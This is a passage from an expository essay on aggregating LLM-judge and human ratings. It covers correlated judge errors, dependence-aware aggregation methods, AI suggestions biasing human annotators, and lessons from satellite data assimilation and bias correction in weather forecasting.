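*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct. Individual models were wrong on 28–36% of the pairs. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes.

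All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with a predicted 94% for independent judges with the same kinds of errors. The judges all gave the same label to 319 pairs, and 9% of those labels were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

An "error" here is a judgment that differs from the human majority's, and whether it is really wrong is debatable when the labellers were divided. Ambiguity isn't the main cause of the shared errors, though, since the panel was still worth only 2.67 independent votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

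Attempts to vary the panel by rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness left the effective number of votes at about 2.2. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94. The three most correlated pairs of judges came from different companies, and a smaller panel with only the best judge from each family was worth 1.93 votes.

These figures suggest that even a noisy human can improve the panel more than another model can. Suppose the nine judges each have an error variance of 1 and a human has a variance of 4, as in the running example. A tenth similar judge would add 0.03 to the panel's precision, while a human with independent errors would add 0.25, more than seven times as much. But if the human's errors had a correlation of just 0.23 with each judge's, the best weight for the human's judgment would be zero.

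### What 32 judges are worth

The effective number of votes depends on what the votes are used for. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 models, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, on three sets of 1,000 items from the same collection. They calculated the panel's effective number of votes in three ways.

| Measure | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
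|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes, counting answers as right or wrong | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 |
| Number of people whose votes would match human opinion equally well | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 |
| Number of people whose deviations would be equally varied | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 |

The first row uses the same formula as before. It treats all wrong answers alike, so it loses information about how the judges differ.

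The second row compares the panel's split of votes with the split among 100 people. If 60 people chose one label, 30 another and 10 the third, an ideal panel would split its votes the same way. A few randomly chosen people wouldn't match the split exactly either. On MNLI, the average squared error is about 0.45 for one person's vote and 0.45 / n for the votes of n people. The 32 models' votes have an error of 0.197, so they match the split about as well as the votes of 2.3 people would.

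The third row measures how many different directions the judges' deviations take. It is larger because it ignores the size of the deviations and whether they cancel when the developer averages the votes. A panel's judges can disagree in many ways and still represent human opinion poorly. The second row is the relevant one for a question of values, where the developer wants to know how opinion divides, while the third is better for finding redundant judges.

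Li and colleagues estimate that adding an unlimited number of judges like these would raise the second row to only 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. On a separate set of 1,000 online comments, a different panel of 32 judges was equivalent to about 1.5 people by the same measure.

Choosing judges more carefully did help. The researchers started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and tried replacing up to two of them. For both panel sizes on all four datasets, they found a panel that was 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate, had 25–56% more variety by the third measure, and matched human opinion better in its votes. The judges they removed ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, and the replacements between 15th and 32nd. The weaker judges helped because the strong ones had largely duplicated each other.

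Li and colleagues used the same items to choose these panels from thousands of candidates and to score them, so luck may explain some of the gains. An improvement of 0.1 points is one item in 1,000. The gains in variety are larger and harder to attribute to luck, but a developer would need human labels to find such a panel and new items to confirm that it was better.

### Errors that people share with models

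People also make some of the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* estimated that ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. That implies an error correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the models. The comparison is rough because the estimate treats people as interchangeable and draws their votes from the same 100 labels that define the correct answer.

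When combining human and AI judgments, it matters more whether models share errors with people than whether they share errors with each other. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated the text-labelling tasks from 14 political science papers with 13 language models, three doctoral students and 165 crowd workers. Recent models agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. The models disagreed with people mainly on texts that people also disagreed about, and they disagreed with each other more on those texts.

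A human and an AI judge can both be unreliable on the same texts without their errors being correlated. If each is equally likely to score a difficult answer too high or too low, whatever the other's error, the covariance is zero and the usual weights still apply. With yes-or-no labels, however, shared difficulty is enough to correlate their errors, as in the earlier example of short and long texts. People who see the AI's answer before giving their own may share even more of its errors.

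Some of this shared difficulty comes from vague instructions. When the researchers clarified unclear labelling rules, disagreement fell among people and among the more capable models. Disagreement between models can therefore help a developer find rules that need rewriting. For texts that remain ambiguous, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* recommends reporting a range of results instead of choosing one correct label for each.

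### Modelling the shared errors

A developer can try to estimate how strongly raters depend on each other, along with their accuracies, instead of assuming they are independent. This idea predates AI judges. *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (2017) builds on a system in which people write many rough labelling rules. A statistical model then estimates, without the true labels, how accurate the rules are and how strongly they depend on each other.

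*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* borrows a model from physics that describes how neighbouring atoms in a magnet tend to line up. Each judge has a tendency to vote yes for each true class, and each pair of judges has a coupling that makes them more or less likely to vote yes together. If v₁, v₂ and so on are the votes, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, then for a given class

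probability of the votes ∝ exp(sum of hᵢvᵢ + sum over pairs of Wᵢₖvᵢvₖ)

Here hᵢ is judge i's tendency and Wᵢₖ is the coupling between judges i and k. If the couplings are the same for both classes, the best rule is still a weighted vote, but the weights differ from those for independent judges. If the couplings differ between classes, the best rule also depends on which judges vote yes together.

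Suppose every judge flags half of the safe answers and half of the unsafe ones, so that each judge alone is useless. The judges vote independently on safe answers, but on unsafe answers they nearly all agree, whether they flag the answer or pass it. A vote weighted by individual accuracy would not help distinguish safe answers from unsafe ones. But with a large panel, a developer could identify unsafe answers almost perfectly by looking for lopsided votes in either direction. The paper also proves that in some cases where every judge beats chance, a method that assumes independence keeps making a fixed share of errors, however many judges the developer adds.

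The researchers tested the models with six judges on three tasks. They fitted the models to the votes alone and used the true labels only to measure accuracy.

| Method | Relevance of search results | Toxic comments | Accuracy of summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 80% | 69% | 60% |
| Weighted vote, assuming independence | 82% | 72% | 61% |
| Ising model, same couplings for both classes | 88% | 77% | 64% |
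| Ising model, different couplings | 90% | 79% | 68% |

These are substantial gains, but the comparison doesn't include the best single judge, which often beat the vote in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The fuller model also needs a lot of data. With six judges, the votes supply 63 free frequencies to estimate 43 unknowns: six tendencies and 15 couplings for each class, plus the share of items in each class. With four judges, it would have 21 unknowns and only 15 frequencies, so the votes could not determine them all. Even with enough judges, the model assumes that pairwise couplings account for all the dependence and that the hidden class it finds is the true answer.

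In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) instead assume that a few hidden factors affect many judges at once. One factor is the answer's quality, and the others are influences such as length or style. One version of the method separates the correlations between pairs of judges' scores into direct links between particular judges and the influence of the hidden factors. It treats the strongest factor as quality and weights the judges by how strongly they respond to it. Another version, for votes and preferences, divides the judges into three groups whose errors are nearly independent once the hidden factors are fixed. It then uses the average products of the three groups' votes to estimate how each factor affects those votes.

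The pairs version had the lowest average error on each of six datasets of numerical scores. Zhao and colleagues report an improvement of up to 26.8% over majority voting. The improvement over the best competing method on each dataset was between 3% and 25%. Results on votes and preferences were less consistent.

| Dataset | Best competing method | CARE, pairs version | CARE, three-group version |
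|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 55.1% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments | 73.9% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU-BETTER | 73.4% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU-SAFER | 73.5% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 64.4% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summarize | 71.8% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

At least one version won on five of the six datasets, but the two versions sometimes gave very different results. On SHP, the three-group version was the best method and the pairs version was the worst. A developer without correct labels could not be sure which version to use. The judges were fairly small models, with at most 14 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the strongest models.

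CARE resisted some crude tricks. When an "answer" consisted only of the words "Thought process:", a majority of judges accepted it as correct 67% of the time, while the three-group version of CARE never did. For the word "Solution", the rates were 56% for the majority and 37% for CARE.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* is more pessimistic about such methods. It tested weights based on the inverse of the correlation matrix, the many-judge version of the formula for two sources. On one dataset, these weights closed 21% of the gap between the majority vote's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges, but on another they did worse than a simple majority. The paper argues that no weighting can get a third independent vote from a panel worth about two. This is too strong in general, because the effective number of votes describes a simple average, and the Ising example shows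 that patterns of agreement can contain information that an average discards. The paper didn't test the Ising models or CARE.

It is harder to decide which hidden factor is quality. If all the judges prefer long answers strongly enough, length will be the strongest factor and CARE will give longer answers higher scores. When it is unclear which factor is quality, Zhao and colleagues suggest checking against a small set of human ratings, but this works only if the raters don't share the judges' preference.

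## Human labels that already contain the AI's opinion

A human label is a second opinion only if the person formed it independently of the AI. Some labelling tools show raters an AI's suggestion before they answer, or ask them to correct an answer the AI has already filled in. Some raters also consult a chatbot without telling anyone. The developer stores the result as a human label and may then merge it with the AI judge's label, even though part of it came from an AI.

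### How far raters move towards a suggestion

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment that measured the effect of AI suggestions on 410 paid annotators. The main part used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic. Five people read each excerpt and chose which of 20 themes it touched on, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends. One group worked unaided. The other three saw the themes GPT-4 had chosen, either as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or as answers already highlighted in the form. The table shows the share of GPT-4's themes that the annotators also chose.

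| Annotators who had to choose the theme | Unaided | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

On net, a majority of annotators accepted more than two-thirds of the suggestions that an unaided majority would have left out. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI did little to prevent this, since majority votes were similar across all three ways of presenting the suggestions. Highlighting the answers in advance produced the most unanimity, at 38%.

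The researchers then graded the models against the labels using an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses themes or adds wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided annotators' labels and 0.79 against labels from annotators who had seen its suggestions, even though its answers were the same both times. Llama 3.1's score rose similarly, from 0.44 to 0.79. The suggestions also changed the conclusions a researcher would draw about the conversations. By majority vote, unaided annotators found people basing decisions on data in 4 excerpts, while annotators who had seen GPT-4's suggestions found this theme in 19.

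Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the results. Annotators failed about 12% of the questions that tested basic understanding, and suggestions made no significant difference to that rate. Those with GPT-4's suggestions spent 66–79 seconds on each excerpt, compared with 54 for the unaided group, though they spent some of the extra time answering a question about the suggestions. The themes were open to interpretation and unaided annotators often disagreed, so the suggestions probably had more influence than they would on a question with a clear answer. For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether the assisted labels were better or worse.

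People also defer to AI on more objective tasks, and how much depends on how the tool works. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), participants checked tables of emissions data that an AI had already annotated. Those who had to enter a correction for every error they flagged corrected significantly fewer entries and missed more errors than those who only had to flag errors, apparently in part to save themselves work. Participants with a more negative attitude to AI made more corrections, including unnecessary ones. The AI's accuracy on the first three tables had no effect on how people treated the next seven, so early mistakes by an AI don't necessarily make raters more careful.

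Asking raters to confirm a pre-filled answer may not help much either. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) studied choice blindness, in which people accept a choice they didn't make as their own. Annotators did not notice when their preferred answer was swapped for the one they had rejected. If people can miss a reversal of their own choice, their approval of a pre-filled answer is weak evidence that they would have chosen it themselves.

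### Paid raters who use chatbots

A developer knows which suggestions its own tool displays, but it may not know whether raters are also using AI in another window. OpenAI has thousands of contractors who help improve its models, and Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported in September that multiple contractors had lost their jobs for using AI to do this work. The dismissals are a poor guide to how common the practice is, because they include only people who were caught.

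Online surveys give a rough idea of how often people use chatbots to help write their answers. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, recruited 250 people in July and August 2025 for a survey about privacy and drones. They recorded keystrokes, pasted text and tab switches, and looked for signs that a chatbot had helped with at least one written answer. The share of participants suspected of using one ranged from under 10% on the recruitment platform Prolific to over 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Every participant had an approval rate above 98% for earlier work, so a high approval rate did not rule out suspected chatbot use.

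Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used a chatbot, or separate people who polished their own answers from people who copied whole ones. Other estimates lie between their two extremes. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a survey in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used language models for open-ended questions. In an earlier study of Mechanical Turk workers, which Xu and Malkin also cite, an estimated 33–46% used them for a task that involved summarising text. None of these studies covers people who compare AI answers for a living. Someone who only has to click on the better of two answers has less to gain from a chatbot, but also leaves no pasted text as evidence of using one.

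Simple countermeasures against AI use had mixed results. Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants not to use AI and suspected none of them of using it, but they had suspected so few participants before that the difference could be chance. When they disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, data quality fell.

When a rater copies a chatbot's verdict, the developer gets another model's judgment recorded as a human's. Even if the chatbot and the AI judge are different models, they are likely to share errors, as the panel of nine judges did. The developer then pays for a human label that may add almost nothing to the AI judge's verdict.

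### Counting the same opinion twice

In the running example, the human's own score is 6 and the judge's is 8. Suppose the human sees the judge's score first and reports the midpoint, 7. The error in this report is half the human's own error plus half the judge's, so its variance is

0.5² × 4 + 0.5² × 1 = 1.25

The report is much more accurate than the human's own score, which has an error variance of 4. But the report is no longer independent of the judge's score, because their errors have a covariance of 0.5.

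The gap between the human label and the judge's score is also half as large as before, so its variance falls from 5 to 1.25. A developer who knows that the judge's error variance is 1 would subtract it and conclude that the human's is 0.25. The human would then appear to be four times as precise as the judge, although the human's separate opinion is only a quarter as precise as the judge's.

A developer who checks a sample of answers against trusted labels would do better. This gives the correct error variances of 1.25 for the report and 1 for the judge. Weighting the two as if they were independent gives the report a weight of 0.44 and produces a combined score of 7.56 with a stated error variance of 0.56. But half of the report is the judge's score, so the combined score really consists of 0.22 times the human's own score and 0.78 times the judge's. Its error variance is

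0.22² × 4 + 0.78² × 1 = 0.80

The score is only slightly worse, because these weights are close to the best weights, 0.2 and 0.8. But the stated variance is about 30% too low.

Having a second person score the same answers gives a good estimate of the raters' error variance when they work unaided. If both people report midpoints between their own scores and the judge's, the judge's contribution cancels when the developer subtracts one report from the other. The difference has a variance of 2 instead of 8, so the developer estimates an error variance of 1 for each person and only 0.25 for the judge, making the judge look four times as precise as it is. GPT-4's F1 score rose for a similar reason.

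| How the developer estimates the error variances | Human label | Judge | Combined score | Stated error variance | Real error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts the judge's known variance from that of the gap | 0.25 | 1 | 7.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Checks a sample against trusted labels | 1.25 | 1 | 7.56 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Compares two people who both saw the judge's score | 1 | 0.25 | 7.80 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
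| Uses the human's own score instead of the report | 4 | 1 | 7.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In the top row, the combined score is no more accurate than the judge's score alone, but the developer believes it is five times as precise. In the other rows, the combined score is nearly as good as it could be, and the main error is in the stated confidence. Raters who have all seen the same suggestion also agree with each other more, which makes a high reliability score misleading.

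### How forecasters met the same problem

Weather satellites measure radiance, the intensity of the radiation that reaches the top of the atmosphere at particular frequencies, and temperature has to be inferred from it. Each radiance is a weighted average over a deep layer of air, and infinitely many temperature profiles could produce the same set of radiances, as McNally explains in *The Assimilation of Satellite Data for Numerical Weather Prediction*, a lecture for the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Producing a single profile, called a retrieval, requires adding prior information, such as the average climate or a recent forecast.

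Eyre (2007), in *Progress achieved on assimilation of satellite data in numerical weather prediction*, shows how errors in the prior enter the retrieval. For a single quantity, the equation is

retrieval error = (1 − gain) × error in the prior + gain × measurement error

With a gain of 0.5, this equation describes a human who reports the midpoint between the judge's score (the prior) and their own score (the measurement). The forecasters were not writing about labels, so the link between retrievals and assisted labels is an inference from the shared equation.

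In the 1970s and early 1980s, forecasters treated retrievals much like temperature profiles from weather balloons. This improved forecasts, especially in the Southern Hemisphere, where other observations were scarce. But by the late 1980s, the effect in the Northern Hemisphere had become neutral and then negative. Derber argues in *Assimilation of satellite data for meteorology* that the retrievals had probably not become worse. Forecasts had improved, so flaws that had once been tolerable now did harm.

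Many of those retrievals used the average climate as their prior, so they were biased towards average conditions. Neighbouring retrievals were biased the same way, which produced errors that followed the weather patterns. Eyre recalls that these error patterns did not tend to appear when forecasters compared the raw radiances with the forecast.

A recent forecast is a more accurate prior, but it creates the double-counting problem. As McNally points out, assimilating the resulting retrieval uses the forecast twice, first to produce the retrieval and then as the background for the main analysis. According to *A retrieval strategy for interactive ensemble data assimilation* (2010), using the forecast as the prior is "considered a no-no by many". The European Centre nevertheless did so from June 1992, with a method that Eyre, Kelly and colleagues (1993) describe in *Assimilation of TOVS radiance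 information through one-dimensional variational analysis*. With this method, a satellite reading that matched the forecast left the analysis unchanged, but the forecasters had to choose the weights carefully to compensate for using the forecast twice.

Measurements of wind at sea show how double counting can keep an error from being corrected. A satellite radar measures how the sea surface scatters its signal, and the result usually fits two nearly opposite wind directions. Choosing the direction closer to the forecast is right most of the time, but if the forecast has put a small storm in the wrong place, it can produce an "observation" that supports the error. Eyre reports that forecasters widely prefer to give the analysis both directions, so that other observations can help decide between them.

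### Removing the forecast's contribution

The more direct remedy is to assimilate the radiances themselves. The innovation is then the difference between the radiances the satellite measured and those predicted from the background forecast. The forecast still fills the gaps in the satellite's information, but it enters the analysis only once. The US National Centers for Environmental Prediction adopted this approach in October 1995, and the European Centre followed in January 1996. Eyre reports consistent benefits in both hemispheres, though they were partly due to better analysis methods introduced at the same time.

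Raw data are not always the best choice. To use them, each centre needs a detailed model of how radiation passes through the atmosphere and how every instrument responds to it. For the radar winds, the relationship between the signal and the wind is so irregular that assimilating the signal directly works badly.

The alternative is to keep the retrieval and remove the prior's contribution, which requires an averaging kernel. This is a set of numbers that shows how strongly each value in the retrieval responds to the real atmosphere. In the midpoint example, the kernel is 0.5, because only half of the reported score comes from the human's own reading of the answer. The calculation goes as follows:

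1. Subtract the judge's contribution from the report: 7 − 0.5 × 8 = 3. This is the human's reading of half the true score, with an error variance of 0.5² × 4 = 1.
2. Work out what the judge's score implies for the same quantity: 0.5 × 8 = 4, with an error variance of 0.5² × 1 = 0.25.
3. Combine the two with the usual gain of 0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.2, which gives 4 + 0.2 × (3 − 4) = 3.8.
4. Double the result to return to the full scale: 7.6.

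This is the best combined score, and its stated error variance of 0.8 is correct. With a single score, the developer could also have divided the 3 by 0.5 to recover the human's 6. Forecasters usually can't do this, because a retrieval contains more values than the satellite's measurements can independently determine. *Comparing satellite data with models* (Eskes, 2024) gives the example of ozone profiles from the TROPOMI instrument, which contain about six pieces of information spread over many more layers. Forecasters therefore apply the kernel to the model's profile and compare the result with the retrieved profile at the same level of detail.

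Joiner and Da Silva (1998), in *Efficient methods to assimilate remotely sensed data based on information content*, developed ways to remove prior information from retrievals and tested them on simulated data. Migliorini (2012), in *On the Equivalence between Radiance and Retrieval Assimilation*, then proved that suitably transformed retrievals give the same analysis as the radiances if two conditions hold. The relationship between the atmosphere and the radiances must be nearly linear over the range of the retrieval's likely error, and the prior must allow for enough variation in the atmosphere, or the retrieval will lose information the satellite collected. According to Hultberg (2023), this work renewed interest in assimilating retrievals.

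Both conditions suggest limits on recovering a person's own opinion from their label. A person who moves halfway towards plausible suggestions but ignores outlandish ones has no fixed kernel, so subtracting half of the judge's score would be wrong for some answers. A person who trusts the AI too much leaves little to recover. For example, someone who moves nine-tenths of the way from 6 to 8 arrives at 7.8 and, on a scale of whole numbers, reports 8, so the original 6 can't be calculated from the label.

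Retrievals are still in everyday use. Eskes notes that Europe's CAMS service, which forecasts air quality and atmospheric gases, mainly assimilates retrievals instead of radiances. This works because the data files normally include the averaging kernel and, where users need it, the prior, so users can work out how much of the retrieval came from the satellite.

### Keeping the human judgment separate

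Collecting the person's answer before showing the AI's is the equivalent of using radiances. The tool can then reveal the AI's answer and let the person revise theirs, as long as it stores both versions. In the running example, the developer would merge the original 6 with the judge's 8. The revised 7 may still be useful, for example as a decision on that answer by itself, but it is not independent evidence. The main drawback is the extra time, because each person has to think about the answer twice. The first judgment may also be of little use if the question is too hard for people to answer unaided.

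In those cases, a tool could show the AI's evidence without its verdict. A person checking a historical claim might see the passages the AI found, but not whether it thought the claim was true. This takes longer than accepting a verdict, and it doesn't guarantee an independent judgment, because the AI may have missed a passage that would have changed the person's mind. Showing the strongest evidence for each possible answer might reduce that risk.

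The developer should record whatever a tool shows the labeler along with the label, just as retrieval files include the prior and the kernel. The record would need to include the suggestion, the model version, how the tool presented the suggestion, and whether the person answered before or after seeing it. This takes little work when the suggestion comes from the developer's own tool. The record also matters if another developer later uses the labels to train or test a model, since nothing else would distinguish a 7 given without seeing the suggestion from a 7 given after seeing it.

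Private use of chatbots is harder to record. Xu and Malkin recommend logging keystrokes and adding instructions and questions aimed at AI. In their tests, AI agents that control a web browser often identified themselves as AI and refused to answer surveys intended for people. But a keystroke log can't detect a chatbot on the rater's phone, and raters may reasonably object to such intrusive monitoring.

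To measure how far the suggestions move people's scores, the developer needs more than a record of what people saw. They can hide the suggestions for a random sample of answers, then compare the gaps between human and AI scores in that sample with the gaps elsewhere. If the gaps have a variance of 5 in the blind sample and 1.25 elsewhere, the typical gap has halved, so people move halfway towards the suggestion on average. With 500 answers in each group and errors that follow a bell curve, the estimate of 0.5 would have a typical error of about 0.02. At Lambert's prices, 500 blind labels would cost from about $500 to more than $5,000. GPT-4's two F1 scores show why the developer should also use only blind labels to grade the AI judge.

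The same comparison works for yes-or-no votes. Suppose a person agrees with the judge on 74% of statements in the blind sample and on 87% when the judge's vote is visible. The person has then adopted the judge's verdict in half of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed. The developer can allow for this when estimating accuracy, but can't tell which votes the person changed and so can't restore the original labels.

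An average also hides differences between people. In *Bias in the Loop*, people's attitudes to AI affected how often they made corrections, so subtracting the same share of the judge's score from everyone's report would adjust some labels too much and others too little. Estimating the share separately for each person requires many more blind labels.

The gap between human and AI scores can also shrink for a good reason. If the AI points out a false date and the person checks it and lowers the score, the two scores move closer together because the person has learned something. Subtracting the AI's contribution would then make the label worse. Developers can separate persuasion from copying by changing some suggestions at random, for instance by showing a 9 when the AI gave an 8. If the reported scores rise by half a point on average, people are moving halfway towards the number itself, since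 nothing else about the answer has changed. The drawback is that developers have to mislead their own raters, who may trust the suggestions less once they find out.

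## Trusted references and the biases that disagreement cannot reveal

Suppose people and AI judges both give confident-sounding answers an extra point. In the running example, the human's 6 should then have been a 5 and the judge's 8 a 7, and the combined score should have been 6.6 instead of 7.6. The gap between the raters is two points either way, so no method that relies on gaps between scores can detect the shared extra point.

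A bias that only one rater has does leave a trace in the average gap. If the human's scores are on average one point below the judge's, the judge may be a point too generous. But the human may equally be a point too strict, or the judge may be three points too generous and the human two. Dee, in *Bias and data assimilation*, gives the relationship as

average innovation = bias of the observations − bias of the background

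and points out that no general method can find the source of a bias from this average alone. Without a true reference, as Dee explains in *Detection and correction of model bias during data assimilation*, forecasters need independent assumptions about the model and the data.

Sometimes a pattern in the disagreement makes one assumption much more plausible than the others. For example, the gap between the European Centre's model and a satellite channel that responds to temperatures in the upper stratosphere rose and fell with the seasons, in opposite directions in the two hemispheres. This strongly suggested that the error was in the model, and independent research data confirmed it. If the gap between human and AI scores jumps on the day a developer installs a new version of the judge, the new version is probably the cause, but the jump doesn't show which version was closer to the truth.

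Changing the weights is a poor remedy for bias. Suppose the judge is one point too generous and the human is unbiased. With the usual weights of 0.2 for the human and 0.8 for the judge, the combined score is 0.8 points too high on average, and its mean squared error is 0.8 + 0.8² = 1.44. The best choice of weights, which gives the human a third, lowers the error only to 1.33. If the developer could subtract the judge's extra point, the error with the usual weights would be 0.8.

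### Variational bias correction

Satellite instruments often have biases larger than the signal that forecasters want from them. Forecasters describe the bias of each channel with a few numbers, such as a constant offset and a term that depends on the thickness of a layer of air. In variational bias correction, they estimate these numbers at the same time as the weather. For a single reading with a constant bias β, they choose the temperature x and the bias β that minimise

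(x − background)² / P + (β − previous estimate of β)² / B + (observation − β − x)² / R

The first two terms keep the temperature close to the background and the bias close to its previous estimate. The last term keeps the corrected observation close to the temperature. A larger B lets the bias estimate change faster.

The method adapts well when instruments change. On 1 November 1986, the bias of one channel on the NOAA-9 satellite shifted abruptly, possibly because of solar flares. Dee shows that a system with variational bias correction, given the old data, at first rejected most of the channel's readings, then adjusted its bias estimate and readmitted the readings over the next few days. When the UK's Met Office adopted the method in 2016, the error in its day-ahead forecasts of the height of a standard pressure level, measured against its own analyses, fell by 7.1% in the Northern Hemisphere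 and 5.9% in the Southern.

The weakness is that the background serves as part of the reference. If the model runs a degree too warm, the calculation can attribute the disagreement to the satellite and add a degree to accurate readings. The altered readings then reinforce the model's error. Dee warns that correcting the wrong source makes the analysis agree with the biased one, and that when it is unclear where the bias comes from, the safest option may be to correct nothing.

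Eyre (2017), in *The effect of NWP model bias on radiance bias correction schemes*, worked out how much of a model's bias survives in a system with one variable. In every cycle the forecast drifts towards a biased state and the observations pull it back. Some of the observations are anchors, which forecasters trust to be nearly unbiased and leave uncorrected. Forecasters adjust the others until they agree with the analysis on average. If the anchors have a weight of a, the corrected observations have a weight of c, and γ measures how fast the model drifts, then in the long run

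bias of the analysis / bias of the model = γ(1 − a − c) / (γ(1 − c) + a)

Eyre set γ to 0.1 and each of the two weights to 0.2 to resemble the Met Office's system. With these values, 21% of the model's bias remains in the analysis and 29% in the next background, more than Eyre expected. The table applies the formula to other mixtures with the same total weight on observations.

| Weight of anchors | Weight of corrected observations | Model bias left in the analysis |
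|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 12% |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 21% |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 35% |
| 0.05 | 0.35 | 52% |
| 0 | 0.40 | 100% |

Without anchors, the observations have no effect at all on the long-run bias, however many there are.

Eyre wrote only about weather, but the same arithmetic suggests a mistake developers could make. A developer might notice that some human raters are stricter than others and adjust everyone's scores to match the judge's average. If the judge is a point too generous and the humans are right, this adds a point to every human score. The combined score is then a full point too high, instead of 0.8 points.

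### What makes a good anchor

The two most important kinds of anchor are radiosondes, the instrument packages that weather balloons carry, and radio occultation. Radiosondes have measured the air in fine vertical detail for over seven decades, but mostly above populated regions. In radio occultation, a satellite receives signals from navigation satellites after the atmosphere has bent and delayed them, which gives information about temperature. Radio occultation covers the whole globe but became common only in 2006, so reanalyses of earlier decades depend more heavily on balloons.

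An anchor helps only if it is exposed to the bias that needs correcting. In *The effective use of anchor observations in variational bias correction*, Francis and colleagues (2023) found that anchors can keep model bias out of the satellite corrections only if similar model bias affects both the anchor and satellite observations. The corrections may therefore be more vulnerable to model bias in regions with few anchors. For labels, this suggests that trusted checks on short arithmetic answers would reveal little about how a judge treats long medical answers.

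The timing of anchors also matters. *The importance of the timing of anchor observations* (Fowler, Francis and colleagues, 2025) studied systems that analyse all the observations in a window of several hours together. The model's bias builds up during the window, so anchors near the end reveal more of it and give better satellite corrections. But very precise anchors at the end can also worsen the estimate of the starting state, because the calculation assumes that the model is unbiased and adjusts the starting state to account for drift that happened later.

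Fowler and colleagues also found that a standard measure of an observation's value can underrate anchors. The measure estimates how much the observations in one analysis improve the next forecast, and satellite readings often score well on it. But those readings are useful partly because anchors kept their corrections accurate over many earlier cycles, and the measure doesn't count that contribution. A developer who judged trusted labels by their immediate effect on a combined score could make the same mistake and remove them.

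Forecasters don't always have enough trusted observations to anchor their corrections. *Constrained adaptive bias correction for satellite radiance assimilation* (2016) describes cases where a strong model bias made the corrections drift, and forecasters responded with ad hoc decisions to leave certain observations uncorrected. The paper instead adds a penalty for large corrections, which relies on a trusted limit on how biased the instrument can be in place of a trusted observation.

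### Correcting a judge's pass rate

A small sample of trusted labels can serve as an anchor for an AI judge. Suppose a judge passes 62% of a system's answers. On a trusted sample, the judge passes 90% of the correct answers (its sensitivity) and rejects 80% of the wrong ones (its specificity). If a share θ of all the answers is correct, then

pass rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

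Solving for θ gives

θ = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.62 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.6

Out of 1,000 answers, 600 are correct, and the judge passes 540 of them. It also passes 80 of the 400 wrong answers, for a total of 620. Rogan and Gladen published a way to correct such totals in medical screening in 1978, and Egami and Shin use the same algebra to correct votes.

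*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that an uncorrected judge overestimates the accuracy of weak systems and underestimates that of strong ones. With these error rates, a system that is right 30% of the time gets a pass rate of 41%, and one that is right 90% of the time gets 83%. The two kinds of error cancel out at an accuracy of 67%. Measured differences between systems also shrink, so a real improvement of ten points appears as seven.

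The corrected figure is much less certain than the judge's many verdicts suggest, because the developer has to estimate the judge's error rates from the trusted sample. Lee and colleagues include this in the variance, which is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + θ² × s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² × t(1 − t)/m₀] / (s + t − 1)²

Here p is the pass rate over n answers, s is the sensitivity measured on m₁ correct answers, and t is the specificity measured on m₀ wrong ones. With 10,000 verdicts and 200 trusted labels (120 correct and 80 wrong), the 95% margin is about 6.9 percentage points. Millions of verdicts would barely narrow it. The developer would do no worse with the 200 human labels alone, which give a margin of 6.8 points.

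Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten answers of each kind first, then collecting more of whichever kind contributes most to the uncertainty. That can be difficult because nobody knows which answers are wrong until someone checks them. If a system is right 95% of the time, a developer has to check about 1,600 answers to find 80 wrong ones.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to use the trusted sample is to measure how far the judge is off on average, then apply that correction everywhere. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, the estimate is

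average judge label on the large set + average of (human label − judge label) on the trusted sample

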